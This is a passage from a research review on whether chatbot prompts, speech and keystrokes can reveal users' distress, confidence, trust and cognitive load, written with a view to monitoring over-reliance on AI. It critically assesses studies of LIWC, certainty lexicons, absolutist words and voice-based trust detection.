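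The recordings did contain information about emotion. Assistants who listened to them without knowing the students' own ratings picked up changes in positive emotion fairly well (a standardized association of 0.37 with the self-reports) and changes in negative emotion less well (0.16). They could hear tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. How much the students talked was also more informative than LIWC's emotion words. Students felt better when they talked more (an association of 0.20) and worse when they talked about mathematics.

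Sun and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kross and colleagues that compared 311 people's Facebook posts with their reports of how they felt around the time of posting. LIWC scores did not track these feelings, but the ratings of people who read the posts did. These readers could not hear tone of voice, so the text itself contained information about emotion that word counting missed. A method that takes context into account might find it.

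*In Search of State and Trait Emotion Markers in Mobile-Sensed Language* (Carlier, 2022) compared spoken answers about feelings with everyday typing by the same people. For two weeks, 60 Dutch speakers in Belgium rated their emotions on their phones up to ten times a day. After each survey, the phone asked them to record about a minute of speech on what they had done and how it had made them feel. A keyboard app also logged what they typed. The statistically significant correlations between their words and their momentary emotions ranged from 0.11 to 0.25 in the recordings and from 0.05 to 0.10 in the typed text.

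In the recordings, people used more negative words when they felt bad. In the typed text, no category of emotion words was significantly related to any emotion. The paper's summary table lists 35 times as many negative as positive emotion words for the typed text, so some categories are probably mislabeled, but this would not change the conclusion because none reached significance. People did write more words, and use "I" more often, when they felt stressed or unhappy. Carlier also tried to predict emotions in observations held back from training. Spoken words explained about 10% of the variance in happiness, while typed words explained at most 1% of the variance in any emotion.

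The comparison is imperfect because the recordings and the typed text differ in more than the question. People made the recordings right after the survey, whereas the typing came from up to half an hour before or after it. Speaking may also be more revealing than writing. In *Fabla*, a study of 73 people, depression correlated with "I" words at 0.31 in spoken diaries but not significantly in typed ones. The spoken result was no longer significant after correction for the 36 comparisons in the analysis. Still, ordinary typing was among the least informative things Carlier measured, and it is the closest of them to chatbot prompts.

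### Long and short texts by the same people

People may express too little emotion in a short text for any method to detect, even when they are trying to describe how they feel. For *Measuring Emotions in the COVID-19 Real World Worry Dataset* (2020), Kleinberg, van der Vegt and Mozes asked 2,500 people in the United Kingdom during the first lockdown to rate their emotions about the pandemic from 1 to 9. Each participant then described these feelings in a text of at least 500 characters and again in one short enough for a tweet. The table shows the correlations between their ratings and the matching LIWC categories, with the variance explained in brackets.

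| Self-rated emotion and LIWC category | Long text (about 128 words) | Short text (about 28 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, anxiety words | 0.33 (10.6%) | 0.18 (3.4%) |
| Worry, anxiety words | 0.30 (9.3%) | 0.18 (3.3%) |
| Anger, anger words | 0.28 (7.6%) | 0.09 (0.9%) |
| Happiness, positive emotion words | 0.22 (4.6%) | 0.13 (1.6%) |
| Sadness, sadness words | 0.21 (4.4%) | 0.13 (1.6%) |

Random error in counting so few words probably explains part of the gap. The participants also used the short texts differently. Many urged others to stay at home and follow the rules, although the instructions asked them to express their feelings. Chatbot prompts have a similar problem, since people usually write them to get something done.

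Kleinberg and colleagues also trained regression models on the words and grammar of the texts. The best models explained 16% of the variance for the long texts and about 1% for the short ones. The best prediction, for worry in the long texts, was off by an average of 1.26 points on the 9-point scale, which the researchers describe as accurate to within 14%. But a model for the short texts that explained none of the variance was off by only 1.38 points, or 15%. Most people gave fairly similar worry ratings, so a guess near the average was rarely far off, and a model's average error means little unless it is compared with the error from guessing the same rating for everyone.

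### Better results when people describe how they feel

Embedding models have produced much higher correlations, such as the 0.60 to 0.79 that Gu and colleagues reached. According to *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, such results approach the highest accuracy theoretically possible. Rating scales are not perfectly reliable, which limits how strongly any other measure can correlate with them. If the monitor in the earlier example used a score that correlated at 0.7 with depression, about 47% of the users it flagged would be depressed, instead of 14%.

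But in many of these studies, researchers asked participants to describe the state being measured. *The Language-Based Assessment Model Library* (Nilsson, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as scoring people's psychological states from their "prompted descriptions". In *Language-based assessments can predict psychological and subjective well-being*, participants answered questions about their satisfaction with life and their autonomy, and the models predicted how participants rated their own well-being.

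A direct question helps because it makes people write about what the study is measuring, so the text is likely to contain the relevant information. It also gives everyone the same topic, so differences in wording have more to do with the writers. When one chatbot user asks about a tax form and another about a breakup, most of the difference between their messages comes from the topic. A high correlation in these studies therefore shows that a model can estimate distress from a description of it, but not that it can detect distress in someone who is writing about something else.

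Results from unprompted text tend to be weaker. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, predicted life satisfaction from Facebook updates with a correlation of 0.36, which explains 13% of the variance. An embedding model predicted harmony in life with a correlation of 0.74, which explains 55%. Part of the gap may arise because Chen and colleagues used an older method and measured people's overall judgment of their lives, which differs from harmony. Nilsson and colleagues' library makes models available for independent testing, so researchers could try them on chatbot prompts whose writers have also rated their mood.

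*Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* describes a task closer to monitoring: estimating changes in each employee's happiness from reports written as a routine part of work. The researchers trained the model on reports from one company and tested it on reports from another, a harder test than using more reports from the same company. They concluded that the reports contain information about happiness, but called the test preliminary. Daily reports also look back on the day, unlike most chatbot prompts.

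Large language models have the same advantage when they read answers to a direct question. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1 read what 9,977 baseball fans wrote about their day at a game and predicted the overall rating each fan had given. It got just over a third of the ratings exactly right and two thirds within one point. These figures should also be compared with a baseline, because if most fans gave an 8, 9 or 10, a program that always guessed 9 would be within one point most of the time.

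### Why averages can succeed where individual scores fail

GPT-4.1 did better at following the fans as a group. Its predictions tracked daily trends in their ratings with a correlation of 0.92 but were about one point too low on average. If the error stays the same every day, such a score could show that distress was increasing, but not how many users were distressed.

*Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (Pellert, Metzler and colleagues, 2021) tested averages on a larger scale. For 20 days in November 2020, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* asked visitors to its website about their mood and collected 268,128 answers. The researchers scored 452,013 posts from the newspaper's discussion forum with LIWC and a neural network trained to recognize positive and negative text. The daily average of the two scores correlated at 0.93 with the share of visitors who reported a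 positive mood (interval 0.82 to 0.97). Daily changes in the text score explained 70% of the variance in daily mood changes, so the correlation was not just due to a shared trend over the three weeks.

Such a high correlation is possible even if individual scores are poor, because random errors cancel out in a large average. For *n* posts a day, the correlation between the average score and the community's true average mood is

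r = s ÷ √(s² + σ² ÷ n)

where *s* is how much true changes in mood move the average score from day to day, and σ is how much single posts differ within a day (both as standard deviations). Suppose that σ is 1 and that a post's score correlates at only 0.2 with its writer's mood. Suppose also that the community's average mood varies from day to day by only a tenth as much as mood varies between individuals. Then *s* is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02.

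| Posts per day | Correlation of the daily average with the community's mood |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 22,600 (as in the Austrian study) | 0.95 |

In this example, the text explains 4% of the variance in an individual's mood but about 90% of the variance in the community's average mood. A chatbot with millions of users would have more than enough messages to estimate average mood this well, but the average would not identify which users were distressed.

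The calculation assumes that the errors in different posts are independent. If many posts on the same day are wrong in the same direction, averaging more of them does not remove the error. On the Austrian forum, for example, the daily share of LIWC's negative words had almost no correlation with mood (0.03), despite more than 20,000 posts a day. On Twitter, the same category had a correlation of −0.74 with mood reported the day before, as expected for negative words. Pellert and colleagues suspect that forum users often complained in Austrian dialect, which the dictionary does not cover. For a chatbot, an exam period or a big news story could change what thousands of users write about at once, and the average distress score might rise even though people felt no worse.

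The type of comparison also matters. Pellert and colleagues followed one community from day to day, so constant features of its language could not affect the result. Earlier studies that they cite compared US regions, which differ in how people write as well as in how they feel, and found that positive words had low or even negative correlations with well-being.

The Austrian result comes from only 20 days during a wave of COVID-19, when many people had the same reasons to feel worse. Pellert and colleagues expect the method to work best when mood varies a lot. They repeated the analysis with tweets, as they had registered in advance, and found a correlation of 0.63. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they included accounts with more followers and compared the tweets with the previous day's mood, but they chose the one-day delay after seeing the data.

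### Whether self-report is the right criterion

Nearly all this evidence comes from comparing text scores with people's own reports, which are assumed to be accurate. If they are inaccurate, a low correlation may be due to errors in the self-reports rather than in the text score. Carlier notes that people who must answer the same survey many times may become careless, and that some give answers they consider socially acceptable. Emotions involve the body and behavior as well as conscious feeling, and measures of these parts often agree only weakly. Sun and colleagues therefore allow that LIWC may capture a part of emotion that people express in words but are not aware of.

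Random error in self-reports is too small to explain the weak correlations. In Sun and colleagues' study, the positive emotion ratings had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 means no random error. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the reliability estimates what it would be without that error. This would raise a correlation of 0.10 only to 0.11.

Sun and colleagues also compared LIWC's scores and the students' own ratings with the ratings of assistants who had listened to the recordings. The students' ratings agreed with the listeners' much better than LIWC's scores did. Changes in LIWC's negative emotion and anger scores had associations of only 0.07 and 0.09 with the listeners' ratings of negative emotion, and none of its emotion scores was related to their ratings of positive emotion. This is good evidence against the idea that LIWC detected real emotion that the students failed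 to report, because the listeners should have noticed some of it. However, the listeners might also have missed emotions that the students did not notice themselves.

The objection is stronger for comparisons between people. The listeners were fairly good at telling when a student felt better than usual, but they barely agreed with the students about who was happier on average (a correlation of 0.13). Two people who feel the same may rate themselves differently, one choosing 4 on a 5-point scale and the other 3. In a between-person study, these differences may hide part of a real relationship. A within-person study avoids this problem because it compares each person's ratings only with their other ratings.

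A mismatch between text and rating is sometimes itself informative. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* describes a fan who rates a game 10 but whose comments lead the model to predict a 5, and questions whether a perfect match should be the goal. A team that wants to know what to improve may learn more from the fan's complaints than from the 10. With distress, though, how the person feels is the thing being measured, so anyone who rejects self-report needs another criterion, such as a clinical interview or later behavior.

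Sun and colleagues agree with Kross and colleagues that LIWC scores may predict important outcomes without measuring what people feel. By the same reasoning, a text score could help predict over-reliance on AI even if it measured distress badly. Researchers could show this only by comparing the score with over-reliance itself, and they would then need to call it something other than a distress score.

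## Certainty and trust: what confident or hesitant wording shows

Over-reliance seems more closely related to confidence than to distress. People who doubt their own judgment may accept a chatbot's answer more readily, and people who trust the chatbot may stop checking it. To use these possible links, a monitor would need software that can tell from people's wording how confident or trusting they are.

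Suppose a user types, "I think the lease ends in March, but maybe I'm wrong." The wording could reflect three things:

- *Felt confidence* is how sure the person is.
- *Expressed confidence* is how sure the person chooses to sound.
- *Accuracy* is how likely the person is to be right.

A text score most directly measures the confidence a writer expresses, which can easily differ from how confident the writer feels and from whether the writer is right. A tenant who has just read the lease may write "I think the lease ends in March" to avoid sounding pushy, while someone who has never opened it may write "The lease definitely ends in March." Interpreting the score as felt confidence or accuracy therefore requires further evidence.

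### Word lists for certainty

LIWC has one category for tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and another for certainty words, such as "definitely". Older versions also counted "always" and "never" as certainty words, but the 2022 version puts them in a separate all-or-none category. Each score is the percentage of a text's words that fall in the category, so it has the same weaknesses as LIWC's emotion scores. For instance, "I'm not certain" contains a certainty word even though it expresses doubt. Internal consistency would not show that people who write "maybe" have doubts. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, Hunter and Grant examined the program's use in forensic and security work and concluded that its counts are not dependable without considerable manual analysis.

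Scoring whole phrases avoids some of these errors. The Certainty Lexicon, which Rocklage, He and colleagues (2023) published in *Beyond Sentiment*, gives each word or phrase a value from 0 (very uncertain) to 9 (very certain). A program for analyzing chats, documented in Conversational Featurizer's *Certainty*, finds the listed phrases in a message and averages their values. If one phrase contains another, as "I know it is" contains "I know it", it counts only the longer one. "I'm not too sure" scores 0.7, and "I'm confident that she is on her way" scores 8.4.

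A message without any listed phrase scores 4.5, the middle of the scale. The documentation's example is "My name is Emily." Emily is presumably certain of her own name, but people rarely say how sure they are of things they take for granted. Averaging can also produce a score near 4.5. If the two earlier examples contain one listed phrase each, a message that combines them scores (8.4 + 0.7) ÷ 2, or 4.55. A score near 4.5 could therefore come from a plain statement of fact, a question that makes no claim, or strong confidence on one point and strong doubt on another. A monitor could leave out messages without a listed phrase, but it would then cover only users who say how sure they are.

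The score also leaves out what the person is certain about. "I'm sure you're right" and "I'm sure you're wrong" express similar certainty, but the first user accepts the chatbot's answer and the second rejects it. This matters less in marketing, the field for which Rocklage and colleagues developed the lexicon, because a product review usually has one clear subject.

The program's documentation defines certainty as a person's subjective sense of confidence. Ratings of phrases show how confident the phrases sound to readers, not how confident a writer feels. In *Verbal expressions of confidence and doubt* (Wesson and Pulford, 2009), 96 British participants used a 7-point scale to rate how much confidence or doubt each of 30 phrases expressed. The average ratings ranked the phrases from most to least confident, but the phrases had no real speaker, so the ratings could not be checked against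 anyone's actual confidence. Testing whether a lexicon measures felt confidence would require people to answer questions in their own words and state how sure they are of each answer.

Grammar also affects how confident a statement sounds. Wesson and Pulford's participants gave 9 of the 30 phrases lower confidence ratings in the past tense than in the present. *Verb Tense*, a study of consumer language, argues that the present tense suggests greater confidence because it makes a claim about how things are. For example, "the food is good" describes the restaurant in general, while "the food was good" describes one meal. Neither sentence contains a word that expresses certainty, so a method that counts such words would miss the difference.

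### Why hedges are ambiguous

Phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", called hedges, can express doubt or politeness. In "I think it's on Tuesday", the hedge probably expresses doubt. In "I think you've sent me the wrong file", written by someone who has the wrong file open, it is more likely to be politeness. Some people also begin many sentences with "I think" out of habit. "Could you maybe make it shorter?" makes no claim, so "maybe" only softens the request. Many chatbot prompts are requests, so a count of hedges would partly measure how polite people are to the chatbot.

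Hedges only partly indicate how much certainty a text expresses, even in scientific writing, where authors use them deliberately. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) collected human ratings of certainty for 2,167 scientific findings. Hedges explained only part of the differences in these ratings. Language models trained on the data could predict both the overall level of certainty and which aspects of a finding were uncertain. A trained model is therefore a better choice than a list of hedges, but it still predicts how certain the text seems to readers.

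Some studies have compared confident wording with accuracy. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* used 299 preregistered attempts to replicate published studies. The wording of the original papers helped predict which results would replicate, even after accounting for many other features of the papers, their authors and the replication attempts. Papers whose results replicated used more confident and detailed language. The researchers suspect that writers whose results failed to replicate were trying harder to persuade readers. If so, a score that mistook persuasive language for confidence would rate the less reliable papers as more confident.

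Similarly, *Linguistic Certainty in Managerial Announcements* reports that company managers whose earlier forecasts were more accurate use more certain language in their current forecast.

In both studies, professionals were writing about something they had investigated, for readers who could later check their claims, so they had good reason to match their wording to their evidence. Chatbot users often ask about things they have not investigated, and they face few consequences for sounding too sure. The papers were also far longer than a typical prompt. Neither study compared the wording with what the writers privately believed, so a link between wording and accuracy does not show that the wording reflected how confident they felt. For example, a manager with a good record may feel entitled to speak firmly.

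### Absolutist words: confidence or depression

Words such as "always", "never" and "completely" allow no exceptions. Older versions of LIWC count several of them as signs of certainty, while some clinical psychologists treat them as signs of all-or-nothing thinking, which cognitive therapists consider a distortion common in anxiety and depression.

*In an Absolute State* (Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone, 2018) tested the clinical reading on posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums. The study started with a list of over 300 absolutist words, kept the 22 most common, and dropped three that most of its five expert judges did not consider absolutist. It then counted the remaining 19, subtracting common false matches such as "not completely", "almost completely" and "hello everyone".

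| Type of forum | Absolutist words (average share of all words) | Standard deviation among members |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (general topics, asthma, diabetes, cancer) | 0.97% | 0.85 |
| Anxiety | 1.45% | 0.97 |
| Depression | 1.45% | 1.00 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.80% | 1.04 |

The paper reports differences from the comparison forums of 3.1 to 4.6 standard deviations, which do not fit the averages in the table. The gap between the depression and comparison forums is 0.48 percentage points, or about half a standard deviation, and the gap for the suicidal forums is about 0.9. The larger figures apparently come from a formula that used roughly the number of forums in place of the number of people. They suggest that the groups of forums differ reliably, but they are a poor measure of how well the words separate one person from another. If the scores were normally distributed, a random member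 of a depression forum would use more absolutist words than a random member of a comparison forum about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap amounts to about one extra absolutist word in 200 words, or in ten 20-word prompts.

Words in LIWC's certainty category were also more common in the anxiety and depression forums than in the comparison forums, and most common in the suicidal ones. A monitor that used this category to measure confidence would rate people writing about suicide as the most confident. Unlike the absolutist list, LIWC's includes "frankly", which is not absolutist, and "perfect", which expresses approval, but leaves out "nothing". The absolutist words still distinguished the groups after Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone adjusted for LIWC's certainty words, negative emotion words and pronouns.

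They also argue that absolutist words reflect a style of thinking more than distress. In forums for borderline personality disorder, which psychologists associate with all-or-nothing thinking, 1.47% of words were absolutist, compared with 1.13% in forums for post-traumatic stress disorder and 1.14% in those for schizophrenia. They expected the same pattern in eating disorder forums, but the figure there was 1.25%, not significantly higher than in the post-traumatic stress forums. Their argument depends on people in all these forums being about equally distressed. Their evidence was that these people used similar numbers of LIWC's negative emotion words, but Sun and colleagues found those words to be a poor guide to how people say they feel.

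Forums for people recovering from depression or suicidal thoughts offer a more persuasive comparison. Members wrote very positively, but absolutist words still made up 1.31% of their posts. If these words mark a lasting style of thinking, a monitor that used them to track a user's mood might miss an improvement.

The forum study had no diagnoses for the members, who were mostly writing about the problem that had brought them there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *'All-or-Nothing' Thinking More Common in People with Anxiety, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation*, Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone caution that people can use all-or-nothing language without being depressed.

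Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026), in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, repeated the comparison with clinical interviews. They recruited 48 German speakers diagnosed with depression, 48 with milder symptoms and 48 who had never been depressed. Three times a day for two weeks, participants recorded how they felt, how they were coping and a thought that might improve their mood. Absolutist words made up 2.12% of speech in the group with depression and 1.60% in the group that had never been depressed, a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, about the same as in the forums. The group with milder symptoms, at 2.03%, did not differ significantly from either.

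The between-person link thus held up in another language, with better diagnoses and in speech instead of writing. People whose share of absolutist words was one percentage point higher than others' rated their depressed mood 0.31 points higher on average, on an 11-point scale. But within one person, when they said something negative, one additional percentage point went with a depressed mood 0.04 points lower at that moment and about 0.01 to 0.02 points higher 12 to 24 hours later. Bauer and colleagues suggest that sweeping statements bring short-term relief and keep depression going in the long run. This is possible, but they had not predicted the reversal, and the effects are so small that the words would be useless for tracking one person's mood. The words also didn't help predict how severe someone's depression would be after the two weeks once the researchers took its earlier severity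 into account, although severity changed little in that time.

Translation caused a further problem because the most frequent word on the German list, "ganz", can be an absolutist word meaning "completely" or a hedge meaning "fairly", as in "ganz gut" ("fairly good"). Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may partly capture vague language. They also did not measure all-or-nothing thinking separately, so the study supports a link between these words and depression but does not confirm that such thinking explains it.

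### Measuring trust by asking about it

Confidence in one's own judgment is different from trust in an AI system, and a user can have both, either or neither. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires, which interrupt the task and can suggest ideas to the people answering them. Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, give the example of a widely used item, "the system is suspicious", which may lead people to judge the system by its suspiciousness.

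They propose having a conversational agent ask open questions instead. To find neutral wording, they convert the words in established trust questionnaires into embeddings and use software to group words with similar meanings. A general term for each group then goes into a question such as "Can you tell me your thoughts on system performance?" If the user says something negative, the agent asks for an explanation.

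The paper works out only how to produce the questions. It leaves scoring the answers for later, so it contains no evidence that a score would agree with a questionnaire. The approach also requires asking people about trust and, as with distress, people who answer such a question will probably reveal more than people who are asking for help with something else. A chatbot company could survey a sample of users with these open-ended questions, but that would not make its ordinary chat logs more informative.

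### Hearing trust in a voice

*Trust-UBA* (Gauder, Riera and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people reveal trust without being asked about it. In its experiments, 160 volunteers, nearly all from Argentina, answered factual questions with help from a voice assistant. Before a series of 18 questions, the researchers told participants that earlier users had rated the assistant either 4.9 or 1.4 out of 5 stars. The highly rated assistant made no mistakes, while the poorly rated one got 6 of the 12 difficult questions wrong, for example by saying that Barcelona is 1,000 km from Madrid, when the distance is 504 km. Most participants who used both versions reported clearly more trust in the highly rated one.

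Ten psychology researchers and practitioners then listened to pairs of recordings from 50 of the participants. Each pair contained six requests to one assistant and six to the other, and the listeners chose which set was addressed to the less trustworthy assistant. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.116 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With two equally common choices, two listeners gave the same answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If all ten were equally skilled and judged independently, they can't have been right more than about two thirds of the time. They also had the advantage of comparing two recordings of the same person, which someone judging a single conversation couldn't do.

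A statistical model did somewhat better. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2020) computed 16 features of each recording, such as speaking rate, pitch and loudness, and tested the model on each speaker after training it on all the others. The best version identified which assistant a participant was talking to with 76% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only three features: syllables per second, typical pitch, and whether pitch rose or fell at the end. In general, participants whose speech changed noticeably spoke faster and at a higher pitch to the reliable assistant.

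The 76% figure is optimistic for several reasons. Pepino and colleagues chose the three features by testing combinations on the same speakers, which tends to inflate accuracy. They also adjusted each speaker's features using recordings from both the trust and distrust conditions, which a monitor would not have for a new user. The model needed a series of questions, because its accuracy on single requests of about five seconds was close to chance. On recordings participants made at home, it did no better than chance, possibly because of background noise, distraction and the smaller amount of usable data.

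The model was also trained to recognize the assistant, and trust was only one difference between the two conditions. People may speak more slowly to a machine that makes mistakes because they want it to understand them. There is some evidence that trust played a part. The model was more confident in the correct label for participants who had rated the two assistants further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. This explains 18% of the variance, so most of the differences in the model's performance had other causes.

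### What remains in text

A transcript loses nearly everything the model used, including pitch and speaking speed, though it preserves the number of syllables. Someone who asks "What is the distance between Barcelona and Madrid?" can use exactly the same words whether or not they trust the assistant. The researchers' earlier, typed version of the experiment also changed how much people trusted the assistant, so trust can vary in typed conversations, but this does not mean that the participants' words revealed it.

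In ordinary chats, users can comment on the answers, which provides evidence that these factual questions did not. "That can't be right" is a fairly clear sign of distrust in one answer. "Are you sure?" is less clear, since it might express doubt or be a routine check by someone who trusts the chatbot. High trust is harder to detect, because a user who believes an answer often has no reason to say so and moves on to the next question. A user who doubts the answer and looks it up elsewhere may write the same text. Monitoring over-reliance requires distinguishing these two users, and their wording may not be enough to do so.

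## Cognitive load: what can be read from typed text

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory, which holds the small amount of information a person is using at the moment. Someone comparing two phone contracts has to keep prices, data limits and notice periods in mind at once. Load could matter for monitoring over-reliance because a person with no working memory to spare might accept a chatbot's answer without checking it.

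Part of the load comes from the task itself (intrinsic load) and part from how information is presented, for example in a badly organized answer (extraneous load). Zhou, Yu and colleagues point out in *Multimodal Behavioral and Physiological Signals as Indicators of Cognitive Load* that the same task can load two people differently, for instance because one knows the subject better. A monitor therefore can't infer load from the topic of a prompt alone.

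### How researchers measure load

Researchers have four main criteria for load:

- *Imposed difficulty.* They give people easier and harder versions of a task. This raises the average load but does not show how loaded each person was.
- *A second task.* People do something else at the same time, such as responding to a tone. The more capacity the main task takes up, the worse they do on the second one. This is impractical outside the laboratory.
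- *Effort ratings.* The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), it covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. People normally fill it in after the task, so it can't show which moment was hard.
- *Physiological signals.* Pupils widen and skin conducts electricity better under load. Sensors can record this continuously, but pupils react more strongly to changes in light than to mental work.

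These criteria also work for conversations with AI. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), participants who had a complex dialogue with a chatbot rated their effort 0.77 standard deviations higher than those who had a simple one, and they also took longer to respond.

### Signs of load in speech

Most research linking cognitive load to language has used speech. Khawaja, Chen and Marcus proposed using linguistic features to measure load unobtrusively, and found in a laboratory experiment that language patterns differed significantly with task complexity.

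The direction of such differences is less clear. Zhou and colleagues summarize a 2014 study of simulated bushfire management, in which people spoke more words, and more words per sentence, when load was high. A harder emergency may require more talking. In the same chapter, they note that people under high load tend to shorten and simplify what they say, because this takes less planning.

Findings on speaking rate also conflict. In a navigation experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, people with a second task spoke more slowly and less fluently. The chapter's table lists fast speech under high load for another study, but the chapter's text describes a drop in speed. In that study, fillers such as "uh" were absent at low load and occurred sometimes at both medium and high load, so they could not distinguish medium load from high.

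In *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations*, Chowdhury (2026) tested how well a model can predict load ratings from natural conversation. In the recordings, 53 pairs of people worked on up to nine tasks over video calls and rated their load on the NASA-TLX after each one. Chowdhury tested the model on each pair after training it on all the others, and reports the main result as a concordance correlation, which is 1 only if the predictions match the ratings exactly. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

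Using 88 voice features, the model predicted a pair's average time pressure with a concordance of 0.42 and its mental demand with 0.22. Predictions were somewhat better, at 0.51 and 0.28, with ten features that mainly described who spoke when. Chowdhury acknowledges that these features may reflect the task rather than the load. One of them counts the 30-second windows in a recording, which largely depends on how long the task lasted. Matching maps took 2.5 minutes and finding differences between pictures took 10, so a model could learn to recognize the task and predict its usual rating.

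### What a typed message keeps

A typed message loses most of these signals, because people send only the finished text. A log of every keystroke recovers some of them.

| Possible sign of load | In the sent message | In a keystroke log |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and breathing | Lost | Lost |
| Speaking rate | Lost | Typing speed is a rough substitute |
| Pauses while composing | Lost | Kept |
| False starts and corrections | Lost once the user deletes them | Kept |
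| Fillers such as "uh" | Rare, since few people type them | Rare |
| Length, vocabulary and sentence structure | Kept | Kept |

Mainly length, vocabulary and sentence structure remain in the sent message. Some of these features rise under load in one experiment and fall in another.

Chat logs usually also contain the time of each message, but the gap between an answer and the next prompt can include reading, thinking and breaks. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that pauses may reflect planning, reading or coordination with other people rather than confusion.

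### What keystroke timing adds

Vizer, Zhou and Sears (2009), in *Automated stress detection using keystroke and linguistic features*, found that typing and wording together could reveal mental stress. Their 24 participants wrote made-up emails, and a model distinguished the mental stress condition from a neutral one with 75% accuracy, according to *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?*. In that later study, 53 people in a laboratory and 924 online typed short strings such as "257187" after a stressful or an easy task. Participants reported more stress after the stressful task, but no model based on 11 typing features could distinguish the two conditions better than chance.

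The two results are compatible. Copying a string requires no composing, so typing could still reveal load when people write their own sentences. The online task also raised stress only slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. However, *Does Peoples’ Keyboard Typing Reflect Their Stress Level?* notes that Vizer and colleagues also had their participants type fixed texts but published only the results for free writing. The 75% is weak evidence because there were so few participants, and stress is not the same as load.

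Pauses are also hard to interpret. Dinc, Kieser and colleagues (2026), in *Combining heavy-tailed keystroke dynamics with eye tracking reveals temporal flexibility*, tracked the eye movements of 55 students as they typed answers to six physics problems, and recorded 131,718 intervals between keystrokes. During pauses shorter than about 0.36 seconds, students spent 84% of the time looking at their answer and 3% looking at the graph in the problem. During pauses longer than about 17 seconds, they spent 23% on the answer and 51% on the graph. Students therefore spent part of many long pauses reading the graph. From keystrokes alone, a researcher could not tell whether a student was studying the graph or stuck.

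Dinc and colleagues also tested whether long pauses were related to performance. Above about 0.37 seconds, the share of pauses that lasted at least *t* seconds was roughly proportional to

1 ÷ t^(α − 1)

where α was about 2.27 for the whole group. At this value, pauses of at least 2 seconds are about 41% as common as pauses of at least 1 second. A higher α means that long pauses are rarer. Students' α had no significant correlation with their total scores (−0.13). On one problem, students with fewer long pauses did better (0.40). On another, they tended to do worse (−0.28), although this correlation was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Long pauses may thus be a bad sign in one task and a harmless or even good one in another.

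Keystroke logs may be better at showing what a writer is doing than how hard the writer finds it. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) compared logs with writers' own reports of their activity. Writing was fastest when people set goals and generated ideas, and much slower when they organized their ideas. Deletions were most frequent when they evaluated their text, so frequent deletions could mean a user is being careful rather than struggling.

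### "Cognitive process" words and thinking

LIWC's categories for words about thinking include insight words such as "think" and "know", discrepancy words such as "should" and "would", and differentiation words such as "but". Researchers often interpret frequent use of these words as a sign of mental effort, reflection or complex thought.

In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) compared such words with performance on a reasoning test. They gave 473 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States four trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer that people can avoid by thinking again. The participants also wrote about what they would do if they saw alarming customer reviews of a restaurant they had booked, and if an online influencer warned against a medicine their doctor had prescribed.

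People who answered more trick questions correctly did not use more insight words (p = 0.61). For each correct answer, they used 0.22 percentage points fewer discrepancy words and 0.18 fewer differentiation words. These relationships explain 1.9% and 1.5% of the variance. The test had only four questions and a reliability of 0.55, but correcting for that would raise the 1.9% only to about 3.5%. People with higher scores also wrote more (correlation of 0.18 between score and word count).

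People's plans were more informative. Each additional correct answer raised the odds of planning to phone the restaurant by 52%, and the odds of planning to consult regulators, journals or official guidance about the medicine by 33%. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that someone who has decided how to check a claim has less need to weigh possibilities in writing. This would explain the lower use of words like "should" and "but", though they proposed it after seeing the results. The study also didn't record whether people would carry out their plans.

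An earlier study of Twitter users, which Weatherhead and colleagues cite, did find more insight words among people who scored higher on a similar test, so the link may depend on the setting. Both studies compared different people with each other and did not track how one person's thinking changed from message to message.

Connecting words such as "however" and "therefore" also seem to be a poor guide to understanding. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing* (Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues, 2026), 97 university students wrote an essay combining two academic texts, with a chatbot available. In the parts they wrote themselves, students who had scored higher on a test of prior knowledge used fewer connecting words per sentence (a correlation of −0.30).

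Insight words are also harder to interpret in prompts, because they can refer to thinking the user wants the chatbot to do, as in "Think carefully about both options."

### Why a short prompt is ambiguous

Suppose a user uploads two contracts and types, "Compare these." At least four explanations fit the wording of this prompt.

| The user | Why the prompt is short | What would help to identify this case |
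|---|---|---|
| Is overloaded | Has no capacity left to write out the details | An effort rating or a second task |
| Is an expert | Knows that two words are enough | A test of prior knowledge |
| Has handed over the thinking | Wants the chatbot to decide what matters | What the user does with the answer |
| Has an easy task | Has little to explain | An independent rating of the task's difficulty |

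Several of these can be true at once; for example, an expert can be overloaded. A user who hands over the comparison may still check the result against the contracts, so handing it over is not necessarily over-reliance.

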